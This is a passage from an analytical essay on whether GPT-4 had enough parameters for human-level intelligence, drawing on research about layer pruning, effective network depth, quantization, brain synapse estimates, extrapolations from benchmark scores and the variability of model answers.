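How much deleting layers harms a network depends on the task and on which layers are deleted. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites an experiment by Gromov and others in which removing half of a network's layers had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but harmed its performance in mathematics. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that deleting an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy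 on a multiple-choice test of common sense by up to 30 percentage points, while deleting a middle or late layer had almost no effect.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained each pruned model on answers written by its intact version. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining parameters on problems of that kind raised it to 51.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%.

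Shrestha and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time. Without certain middle layers, Llama could no longer reliably give the first token of the answer to sums like (7 + 5) − 6. Qwen lost track of brackets in code. The deletions therefore damaged basic skills as well as causing rambling or repetitive text. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that models stop benefiting from longer reasoning once more than a very few layers are removed.

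### How much depth a network uses

Deleting layers is a crude test, so Csordás and colleagues also examined what the layers do in an intact network. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a list of numbers kept for each token. They skipped one layer's addition and measured how much the later layers and the final prediction changed. They did this mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on problems from GSM8K.

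The first half of the network built up results that later layers used. In the second half, the layers depended little on one another. Skipping one of them while the network processed a token affected the prediction made at that token about as much as skipping an early layer did, but it barely affected predictions at later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and computes little that the network can reuse.

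Harder questions did not make the networks use more of their depth. The layers that mattered were about the same for easy and difficult mathematics problems, and for questions that combine two or more facts. Each layer of a shallow network corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in a deeper one. The deeper network seemed to spread similar work over more, smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms the pattern in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and across different kinds of training.

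One proposed cause is the network's design. Most large transformers rescale the running list of numbers before each layer processes it, which makes training more stable. *Void in Language Models* (2025) explains that the numbers can grow so large with depth that a late layer's addition hardly changes them. If that is right, a network of the same size with a different design or training method could make better use of its late layers. This supports the weak version of the argument more than the strong one, because a prompt can't bring out useful work that a layer never learned to do.

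### Why redundancy is not the same as spare ability

A part of a network can look redundant on short questions and still be essential for long ones, so these results don't show that a network needed only half its size if half its layers can be removed. Suppose a network computes each step of a problem in three separate places and uses the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If two of the copies are deleted, accuracy on a one-step question falls from 99.3% to 95%, and a researcher might call those copies redundant. On a problem of fifty steps, the chance of getting every step right falls from 70% to 8%.

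This is only an illustration, but it fits the evidence that compression hurts written reasoning much more than multiple choice. It also shows why nobody can simply put the extra copies to other uses, since they were providing reliability, which GPT-4 lacked most. Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models also tend to score better despite their apparently idle layers, a pattern that held across 132 base models even after allowing for other differences in scale.

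The amount of backup also varies between networks. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effect of rounding only the parts of a network that fetch information from earlier in the text. In the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, 41% of those parts' lost contribution showed up in the output, because other parts made up for the rest. In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, 98% showed up. Larger models may tolerate rounding better overall, as the Qwen3 results suggest, and still have less backup for a particular function.

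### Heavy training and low precision

If training gradually fills a network with information, a heavily trained network should have less slack and suffer more from rounding. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern in small networks of 30 to 220 million parameters. For a network with N parameters that has trained on D tokens, rounding to P bits raised the loss by approximately

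δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c),

where C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the results. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter, D/N. It also grows exponentially as P falls. With enough training, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text, so that a rounded network got worse the longer it had trained. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, leaving less room for error in each one.

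On that view, GPT-4 had plenty of unused capacity. According to the unconfirmed figures, it was trained on about 7 tokens per parameter, or perhaps several times that if we count only active parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of training text causes the damage from rounding. They point instead to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers usually lower towards the end. The model SmolLM3 trained on about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and for most of that time the damage stayed roughly level. It rose sharply only when the developers began to lower the rate. In the researchers' own experiments with a network of 160 million parameters, once the rate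 had been lowered, rounding did about as much damage after training on 10 billion tokens as after training on 100 billion.

Their evidence is stronger for large models because they studied networks of up to 32 billion parameters and varied the learning rate separately from the amount of text. Longer training usually goes with a lower final learning rate, which explains why heavily trained models are often more fragile in practice. Fragility is therefore a poor measure of how full a network is, and comparing GPT-4 with Llama 3 reveals little about GPT-4's unused storage.

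### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, in order, and nothing flows back from a higher layer to a lower one. As Csordás and colleagues note, this means the number of layers limits how many steps of calculation the network can do in sequence. Llama 3.1 70B uses the same 80 layers to compute its next token whether that token completes a greeting or a proof. Widening the layers lets a network do more calculations in parallel, but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps.

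Computer scientists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems using threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so this limit does not rule it out and cannot explain GPT-4's trouble multiplying five-digit numbers.

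Following a long shuffle is probably outside TC⁰. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and each instruction in a list rearranges the cups. We would normally find the ball by applying the instructions in order. If a widely believed conjecture about TC⁰ is true, no transformer of fixed depth can immediately give the right answer for lists of every length. A deeper network can handle longer lists, but some lists will be too long for any given network. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use it to determine whether GPT-4 had enough layers for any particular question.

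A chain of thought removes the limit. The model can write down where the ball is after each instruction, so each pass handles only one rearrangement. The written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, where the next pass can use it. With L layers and T tokens of working, the longest possible chain of steps grows from L to L(T + 1). For 80 layers and 500 tokens, that is 40,080 steps instead of 80. If the number of working tokens can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a transformer can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This result shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

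### Two-step questions without written reasoning

Language models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately unless they write down the intermediate result, even though a network with dozens of layers should easily be able to perform two steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research finding that a model may correctly retrieve the linking fact in its lower layers without its higher layers using it.

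Allen-Zhu (2025) tested two-step questions in *Canon Layers at Scale*, a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. The full write-up appeared in November 2026. He trained 64 networks from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of high-quality web text. They included ordinary transformers and three kinds of "linear" network, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of the full text. Half of the networks had Canon layers, small additions that mix each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it.

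The test consists of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, such as "Clara was born in the year of 1962". Three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The last asks for the birth year of one of these other people, which the model must give immediately. Guessing among the three years succeeds 33.3% of the time.

Almost every network scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. Solved examples in the prompt made no noticeable difference. When the text stated a person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, every network found the year at least 99% of the time. The networks could do each step separately, but they could not reliably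 do the steps in sequence without writing anything in between.

A shortage of parameters is unlikely to be why models struggle to follow several links in a row. Allen-Zhu recounts earlier experiments in which transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned to do this when their training data contained plenty of suitable examples. Models seem to learn the skill very slowly from ordinary web text, probably because predicting it rarely requires combining two facts at once. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends mixing such examples into pretraining from early on.

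He also argues, based on two earlier studies of other skills, that a short later stage of training would not supply the skill. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics could not learn to correct mistakes through fine-tuning unless the fine-tuning was about as long as pretraining. In the other, models that could recall facts struggled to compare or classify them without writing them down first. He did not try to teach two-step questions to the 64 networks afterwards, and he says adding the skill late is possible but takes a lot of resources. His claim is therefore a reasonable prediction that still needs a direct test. If it holds, it counts against the strong version of the argument for skills of this kind, because light fine-tuning could not add a skill that the model had not learned in pretraining.

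The networks' design made a large difference to a simpler skill, finding a directly stated birth year. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences, an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 39.8% of the time. A version with Canon layers and a matching change to how it tracks word order succeeded 93.1% of the time, with only 0.15% more parameters.

None of this shows that GPT-4 lacked the two-step skill. The largest network in the study had less than a two-hundredth of GPT-4's reported parameter count, and Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill. There may also be a way to teach it without written reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes models trained to carry out extra internal steps, using examples that show what each step should contain. On a different set of two-step questions, these models came close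 to the accuracy of models that wrote out a chain of thought. Because the method changes both the training and the number of steps, we can't tell from it which of the two the ordinary networks were missing.

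## How many parameters human-level intelligence needs

Whether GPT-4 was large enough depends on N*, the smallest number of parameters that suffices for human-level intelligence under the best training. Most estimates of N* start from the human brain.

### Synapses and parameters

The closest thing in the brain to a parameter is a synapse, a junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, much as training raises and lowers parameters. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collects published synapse counts. A standard textbook gives 100 trillion for the whole brain, while another source gives 150 trillion for just the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles perception, language and planning. Nowinski's lowest and highest assumptions about neurons and their connections imply a range from 15 trillion to about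 2,000 trillion. People who compare the brain with GPT-4 usually use 100 to 300 trillion, which is 56 to 167 times GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters.

This gap may mean that GPT-4 was about a hundred times too small, which would make the second premise false. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his estimate that the technology behind ChatGPT has 500 billion to a trillion connections. He said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. In a panel that October, recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that such systems pack far more knowledge into far fewer weights than the brain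 does, and are probably a better form of intelligence that needed too much energy to evolve.

If GPT-4 held 300 times as much knowledge as a person and had a hundredth of the connections, it held 30,000 times as much knowledge per connection. But someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years encounters only about 220 million words, or 300 million tokens. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, more than 40,000 times as many, so it would have learned about 150 times less per token than the person did. This comparison is rough, because people also learn from their senses and much of GPT-4's text repeated itself. Still, people can't know facts they never encountered, so Hinton's observation is weak evidence about which system learns better, and better evidence that a trillion parameters can hold more knowledge than any person has.

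### How much a synapse can store

Both readings treat a synapse as roughly equal to a parameter. Neuroscientists have tested this by estimating how many different strengths a synapse can have.

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a synapse could store 4.7 bits. It used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. A synapse's strength closely follows the size of its spine, a small bump on the receiving cell. Occasionally one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of the same cell. Both have received the same signals, so learning should have made them equally strong, and any difference in spine size shows how imprecise the process is. In 17 such pairs, the sizes typically varied by only about 8%. The largest spines were 60 times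 the size of the smallest, which leaves room for 26 distinguishable sizes, each about 17% larger than the last. With 26 possible sizes, a synapse could store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

Later estimates are somewhat lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) revised the figure to between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five distinguishable sizes, or 2 bits, in another part of the hippocampus. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals and brain regions.

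These figures measure something different from the 3.6 bits per parameter found in language models, though the numbers are similar. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper limit. An observer could reach that limit by inspecting every synapse directly, but a brain has to retrieve the information through the firing of its cells. The 4.7 bits should therefore be compared with the 16 bits that a parameter usually takes up in memory, of which a network can use only a fraction. However, the brain can also store information in which cells it connects, and choosing one partner out of 1,000 could add up to 10 bits.

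Even if each synapse stores only 2 to 4.7 bits, the human brain's 100 trillion synapses could hold 25 to 59 terabytes, about 30 to 70 times the highest estimate of GPT-4's capacity.

### Which synapses to count

Much of the brain does work that a system for intellectual tasks doesn't need. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Controlling a body also requires responses within milliseconds, which takes a lot of parallel processing. Leaving out the cerebellum removes most of the neurons but a smaller share of the synapses, so it lowers the parameter estimate by less than a factor of five.

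In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about insects or celebrities. A tenth of the cortex's 150 trillion synapses is 15 trillion, about eight times GPT-4's parameter count instead of a hundred times. This comparison probably understates the gap, since people also use the rest of the cortex to plan, picture things and check their work.

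Some synapses also duplicate one another. Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately how to find edges in an image, whereas an artificial network can apply one set of parameters to every part of the image. The visual cortex makes up about 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no equally neat explanation for the rest. He suggests more broadly that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

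### How much a person remembers

In *How Much do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated memory from what people could recall or recognise, rather than from the number of synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains that the brain is highly redundant, and having many synapses doesn't mean that they all add to memory.

Landauer treated each picture as if the brain stored it under a random code, and calculated how long the code had to be to explain how accurately people recognized pictures. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 pictures, each with a random 14-bit code, which allows 16,384 codes. A new picture then has about a 6% chance of sharing a code with an old one and wrongly seeming familiar. More mistakes would imply shorter codes. Landauer concluded from several tasks that people retain about two bits a second, or roughly a billion bits over a lifetime.

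At 3.6 bits each, 280 million parameters could hold a billion bits. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was nowhere near human intelligence. Either its training was extremely poor or intelligence needs much more than the capacity to store what a person can recall. Landauer warned against reading his billion-bit estimate as a measure of ability, titling a follow-up article *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His tests also left out most of what people know but cannot report, such as how to recognise a voice or follow an argument.

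Byrnes tried to include that knowledge. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it knew a hundred times more about language and facts than any person. The language-like tenth of the cortex would then hold about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10. As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would gather 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 100 gigabytes corresponds to about 220 billion parameters, an eighth of GPT-4's reported size.

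One reader objected that this method is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language ability requires. The objection is strong, because GPT-3 could have stored more facts than a person and still lacked whatever lets people use facts well. Byrnes answers that people's advantage lies mostly in how they learn rather than in extra stored information.

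The estimates differ by a factor of a million:

| What is counted | Estimate | Equivalent parameters | Compared with GPT-4's 1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses, one parameter each | 100 to 300 trillion | 100 to 300 trillion | 56 to 167 times as many |
| A tenth of the neocortex's synapses | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 8 times as many |
| Everything the brain has learned (Byrnes, revised) | up to 100 gigabytes | up to 220 billion | an eighth |
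| What a person can recall or recognise (Landauer) | about a billion bits | 280 million | one 6,400th |

If a network can reproduce whatever matters in a synapse with a few parameters, the top row makes the first premise plausible, since a system with a few hundred trillion adjustable connections is enough for human-level intelligence. None of the rows establishes the second premise. GPT-4 could almost certainly have stored a person's knowledge, but the brain may need its extra synapses for calculating or learning.

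### Estimates from computing power

Two well-known reports from 2020 looked at how fast the brain computes. In one, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to match what the brain does. One of his methods starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to reproduce, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

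Byrnes prefers the low end of each range and treats 10¹⁴ as a generous upper limit. He compares simulating neurons to using a laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator, when the laptop could multiply the numbers directly. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. A commenter replied that the brain's connections are sparse, while graphics chips work efficiently only on dense blocks of numbers and must fetch each parameter from memory. By that reasoning, the job would take about a hundred such chips.

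The number of operations a network performs per second depends on how fast it runs as well as on its size. GPT-4 probably used 100 to 500 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter. Writing 50 tokens a second would then take 1 to 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is within Carlsmith's range. Writing at the pace of human thought, which Aschenbrenner put at 100 tokens a minute, would take a thirtieth as many. A small network can match the brain's operations per second by running faster, but that doesn't give it more storage or layers.

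Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had to make this conversion for her report on "biological anchors", which forecast when training a transformative AI would become affordable. She took 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain and assumed that an artificial system would need about ten times as many. If such a system took 50 steps a second with two operations per parameter, 10¹⁶ operations a second would correspond to 100 trillion active parameters. At 100 steps a minute, the figure would be 3,000 trillion. Another of her anchors based the number of parameters on the information in the human genome, about 750 megabytes, which gives less than a billion. Cotra did not know which anchor was right, so she spread her probabilities over several. The anchors differ so much that they can be used to argue either that GPT-4 was too small or that it was large enough.

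### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that most of a large model's parameters are used for memorisation that intelligence doesn't need. He described a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that would give up encyclopaedic knowledge in exchange for ability and look up facts it lacked. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that October, he suggested that even a billion parameters might eventually be enough. He argued that networks have to be large to compress the web pages used in pretraining, which are mostly of very poor quality, and that better text would leave them less to memorise.

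If Karpathy is right, N* is roughly a thousandth of GPT-4's size and the second premise holds easily. The storage measurements support part of his case, since facts take up parameters and useless text crowds out useful facts. But they don't show how small the rest of the model can be. To look up the right fact, a model must know enough to notice what it is missing and to understand what it finds. Someone without medical knowledge could search a medical library for a long time without recognising the relevant page. Small models may also fall short if, as Goedecke suggests, reasoning relies on broad concepts that they lack the room to form. Karpathy's proposal is best treated as a prediction, to be tested by building small models and giving them difficult work.

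### Extrapolations from test scores

We can also estimate N* without using data about the brain, by testing models of several sizes and extrapolating their scores to human level. Such estimates have a poor track record.

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested six models from 44 million parameters to the 280 billion of Gopher, DeepMind's largest at the time. All six had learned from the same collection of text. The tests included PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do an everyday task, and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy did not fit the suitcase because it is too big." The researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the model's size. For N parameters, their published PIQA scores give approximately

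accuracy = 28.5 + 4.75 log₁₀ N.

Every tenfold increase in size thus adds 4.75 percentage points. Gopher scored 80.5%, people score 95%, and the line reaches 95% at about 100 trillion parameters. The projections for all four tests were:

| Test | Gopher | People | Parameters projected for human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues) | 79.1% | 95% | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 80.5% | 95% | 102 trillion |
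| WinoGrande | 71.1% | 94% | over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa (people's motives and feelings) | 50.2% | 84% | over 10¹⁸ |

OpenAI soon reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, close to what the 2021 trend line predicts for 1.8 trillion parameters. On WinoGrande, however, GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing five examples, while the line predicts 76%. A score that high would take about 170 trillion parameters on the trend line. The examples in the prompt cannot explain much of the difference, since Gopher gained only 3.5 points from 64 examples.

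*Think Twice* (2026) compares open base models, most with about 4 to 12 billion parameters. They scored roughly 76 to 82% on PIQA and 61 to 71% on WinoGrande, and the best of them matched the older Gopher, which is more than twenty times their size. But the models were still well below human level, and small base models have improved on these two tests much less than the general progress of AI might suggest.

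The original study included a result that casts doubt on its projections. UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on examples from common-sense tests, beat Gopher by more than 10 points on every one of those tests. On Social IQa it scored 83.2%, less than a point below people, with about a ninety-millionth of the projected number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues left such training out of their models because they wanted to know what a model learns from ordinary text, and training on a test's examples can teach a model the test's quirks as well as common sense. But UNICORN's result is more relevant than the projection to whether a network has the capacity for the task.

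The scores also depended on things unrelated to size. Changing the wording of the prompt and the scoring method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's PIQA result from 62.5% to 78.7%. On the fitted line, a gain that large would take a network more than 2,000 times bigger. Gopher scored 73.2% on PIQA without seeing the questions, by choosing the more natural-looking answer.

A far larger number comes from Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, who projected that general language tasks would require 10²⁶ parameters. They counted how many wrong answers a model gives before the right one. In their data the probability of k failures falls approximately as

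P(k) ∝ k^(−α).

A larger α means long runs of failure are rarer. The average number of failures is finite only if α is above 2, and the variance only if it is above 3. Zhan and colleagues call a model autonomous once α passes 3. They measured α for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drew a straight line through the results on logarithmic scales, and extended it. For mathematics, law and programming, the line reached α = 3 at around 10¹⁸ parameters.

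Zhan and colleagues' models differed in size by a factor of 144, and the projection to 10²⁶ parameters extends the trend by a further factor of more than a thousand trillion. The general task was to predict the next word of web pages. People can't do this reliably either, because the writer could often have chosen other words, so an α of 3 on this task isn't a measure of human-level intelligence. Zhan and colleagues also observed that newer models tended to do better than older ones of similar size.

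Later evidence also counts against the projection for mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model used in the ThinkBit compression tests, solved 91.2% of a set of competition problems when it could reason in writing first. This shows how much a change in training and use can achieve at a size where the trend predicted very little success. It doesn't strictly refute the projection, which concerns how long a model keeps failing on the problems it finds hardest.

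Both projections estimate how large a network would have to be if developers kept training it in the same way. N* is the size needed with the best possible training, so it can't be larger than the projected figure and may be far smaller. A huge projection is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 was too small. The failure of such a projection doesn't show that GPT-4 was large enough either, because the models that beat the trend had yet to reach human level on tasks harder than choosing between two answers.

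### Learning from few examples

People learn from far less material than language models do, and they keep learning throughout their lives, which GPT-4 did not do. If those differences explain the gap between GPT-4 and human intelligence, the gap cannot be measured by counting parameters, as all of these estimates do.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, made the first half of this case on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He said that models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they apply less of what they have learned to tasks they haven't practised. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He argued that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People's quick progress in those subjects suggests that the brain has a better way of learning.

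In a June 2025 essay, Patel focused on the second half. He argued that a new employee is valuable after six months mainly because of what they have learned on the job, whereas a model starts each session the same way it started the last. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way, he argued, however good the notes became.

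Hinton had offered a reply at a 2023 panel. In CBMM's transcript, he objects that people used to compare a university student, who brings years of experience to a new task, with a network that had learned nothing. The difference is much smaller if we give the student and a trained large language model a few examples of something new. On this view, the enormous amount of pretraining text corresponds to a person's whole upbringing, and perhaps to evolution as well. This answers the complaint about learning a new task of a familiar kind, but it doesn't answer Patel, because what a model learns from examples in its prompt disappears when the conversation ends.

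Fast learning might also depend on size. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed that the brain is a very large network trained on little data, while language models are smaller networks trained on a great deal. Animals grow synapses easily but gather experience slowly, whereas AI companies have plenty of text but limited memory on their chips. Byrnes came to accept a version of this in 2024. A learner with spare capacity can keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas and strengthen the few that later experience supports. It could then discard the rest, which would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and then compressing it. But Byrnes still doubts that size is the main reason people learn so efficiently. If size is the main reason, GPT-4 could have been too small to learn as quickly as a person does, even if it was large enough to hold an expert's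 knowledge.

Storage is unlikely to prevent a model from learning on the job. Even at Byrnes's high rate of 100 bits a second, a working year of 2,000 hours would add 720 million bits, which about 200 million parameters could hold. That is roughly 0.01% of GPT-4's parameters. Adding new knowledge without damaging the old is harder. When Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta trained a model on new facts in 2025, ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters cut its score on older factual questions by 89%. They then tried a network with a large bank of memory slots, and changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than other text did. This network learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the older questions fell by 11%. In this experiment, forgetting depended mainly on which parameters the training changed, though remembering separate facts is much easier than acquiring the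 judgement of an experienced employee.

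## What GPT-4's erratic answers show about its reasoning

The argument's third premise is that GPT-4's good answers came from real reasoning, and the fourth is that its bad answers came from how it was trained or used. Researchers tested both premises in 2023 and 2024, mainly by changing a task slightly and checking whether GPT-4 could still do it.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they say. Someone who knows English grammar well can still lose track of a long sentence when tired. Similarly, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

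Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they gave each model a passage without its last word and read off the probability it assigned to the missing word. They then put the same passage inside a question asking which word was most likely to come next. To do well on this version, a model has to interpret the question as well as predict the word, and the models generally gave the right word a lower probability. Hu and Frank made similar comparisons for grammar, number analogies and trick questions. One trick question asks for the price of a coat if a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. (The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.)

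The extra demands hurt small models more than large ones. The difference was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and analogies, but not for the trick questions, and the Pythia family of models mostly did not fit the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the less demanding versions of the tasks.

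A model can therefore fail a test despite having the ability being tested, but this gives only limited support to the argument about GPT-4. If task demands hide less ability in larger models, they should have hidden less in GPT-4 than in any model Hu and Frank tested. GPT-4 had also been post-trained to answer questions, unlike their base models.

### Three kinds of erratic answer

People called GPT-4 erratic for three different reasons:

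- It gave different answers to the same prompt. A model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. If it gives 42 a probability of 0.60 as the answer to 17 plus 25, it will answer wrongly four times in ten.
- It gave different answers to two wordings of the same question.
- It failed steadily at one task while succeeding at another that looked no easier.

If GPT-4 answers the same prompt correctly only some of the time, its weights can produce the right answer, though perhaps only by luck. Sensitivity to wording is harder to interpret. The essay *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* treats it as a sign that such models do not understand language as people do. The essay concedes that people are sensitive to phrasing too, so it gives most weight to changes that make a model fail but that a person would not notice. However,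 a model that has an ability but needs the right prompt to use it would also fail after such changes. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to find a wording that works and then check that it keeps working on new questions.

Consistent failure is the most informative result, because chance can't explain it. Most of the well-known studies of GPT-4's reasoning tested for this kind of failure.

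### What repeated attempts can show

A common measure of how answers vary is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 20% chance of success per attempt, the probability of failing all ten times is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so pass@10 is 89%. This is not necessarily strong evidence of ability, because blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with five options would have the same pass@10.

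In practice, a model's attempts tend to fail together because they come from the same weights and the same prompt. If the model lacks a fact or misreads the question, another attempt rarely helps. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 20%, but ten attempts at each problem solve only about 50% of the set. Three independent attempts with a 20% chance each would do about as well. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes such cases with an "effective number of independent trials", and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats the formula for independent attempts as an upper limit.

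For a set of problems with different success rates pᵢ, pass@k is 1 minus the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if enough of the problems are very hard, the unsolved share eventually falls only in proportion to k^(−α), where a smaller α means slower progress. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that in real models, failures on any single problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over all problems followed the slower curve.

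When GPT-4 failed a programming problem, it often failed again on further attempts. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked it to write programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. On 53 problems where the change mattered, single attempts succeeded 40.5% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 99% of them. Ten attempts solved 65%, so GPT-4 failed all ten on about a third of the problems.

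A low score on the first attempt is a poor predictor of the score after more attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on arithmetic in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. On three-digit additions, its score rose from 8% on the first attempt to 98% within 32 attempts. On multiplications with seven or more digits, its score was zero on the first attempt and still zero after 32.

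### Common answers and common tasks

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. They tested an early version on a wide range of tasks, including drawing objects by writing code and altering melodies. Their case rested mainly on striking examples, which can show that GPT-4 sometimes did something remarkable, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would still succeed if the task changed slightly.

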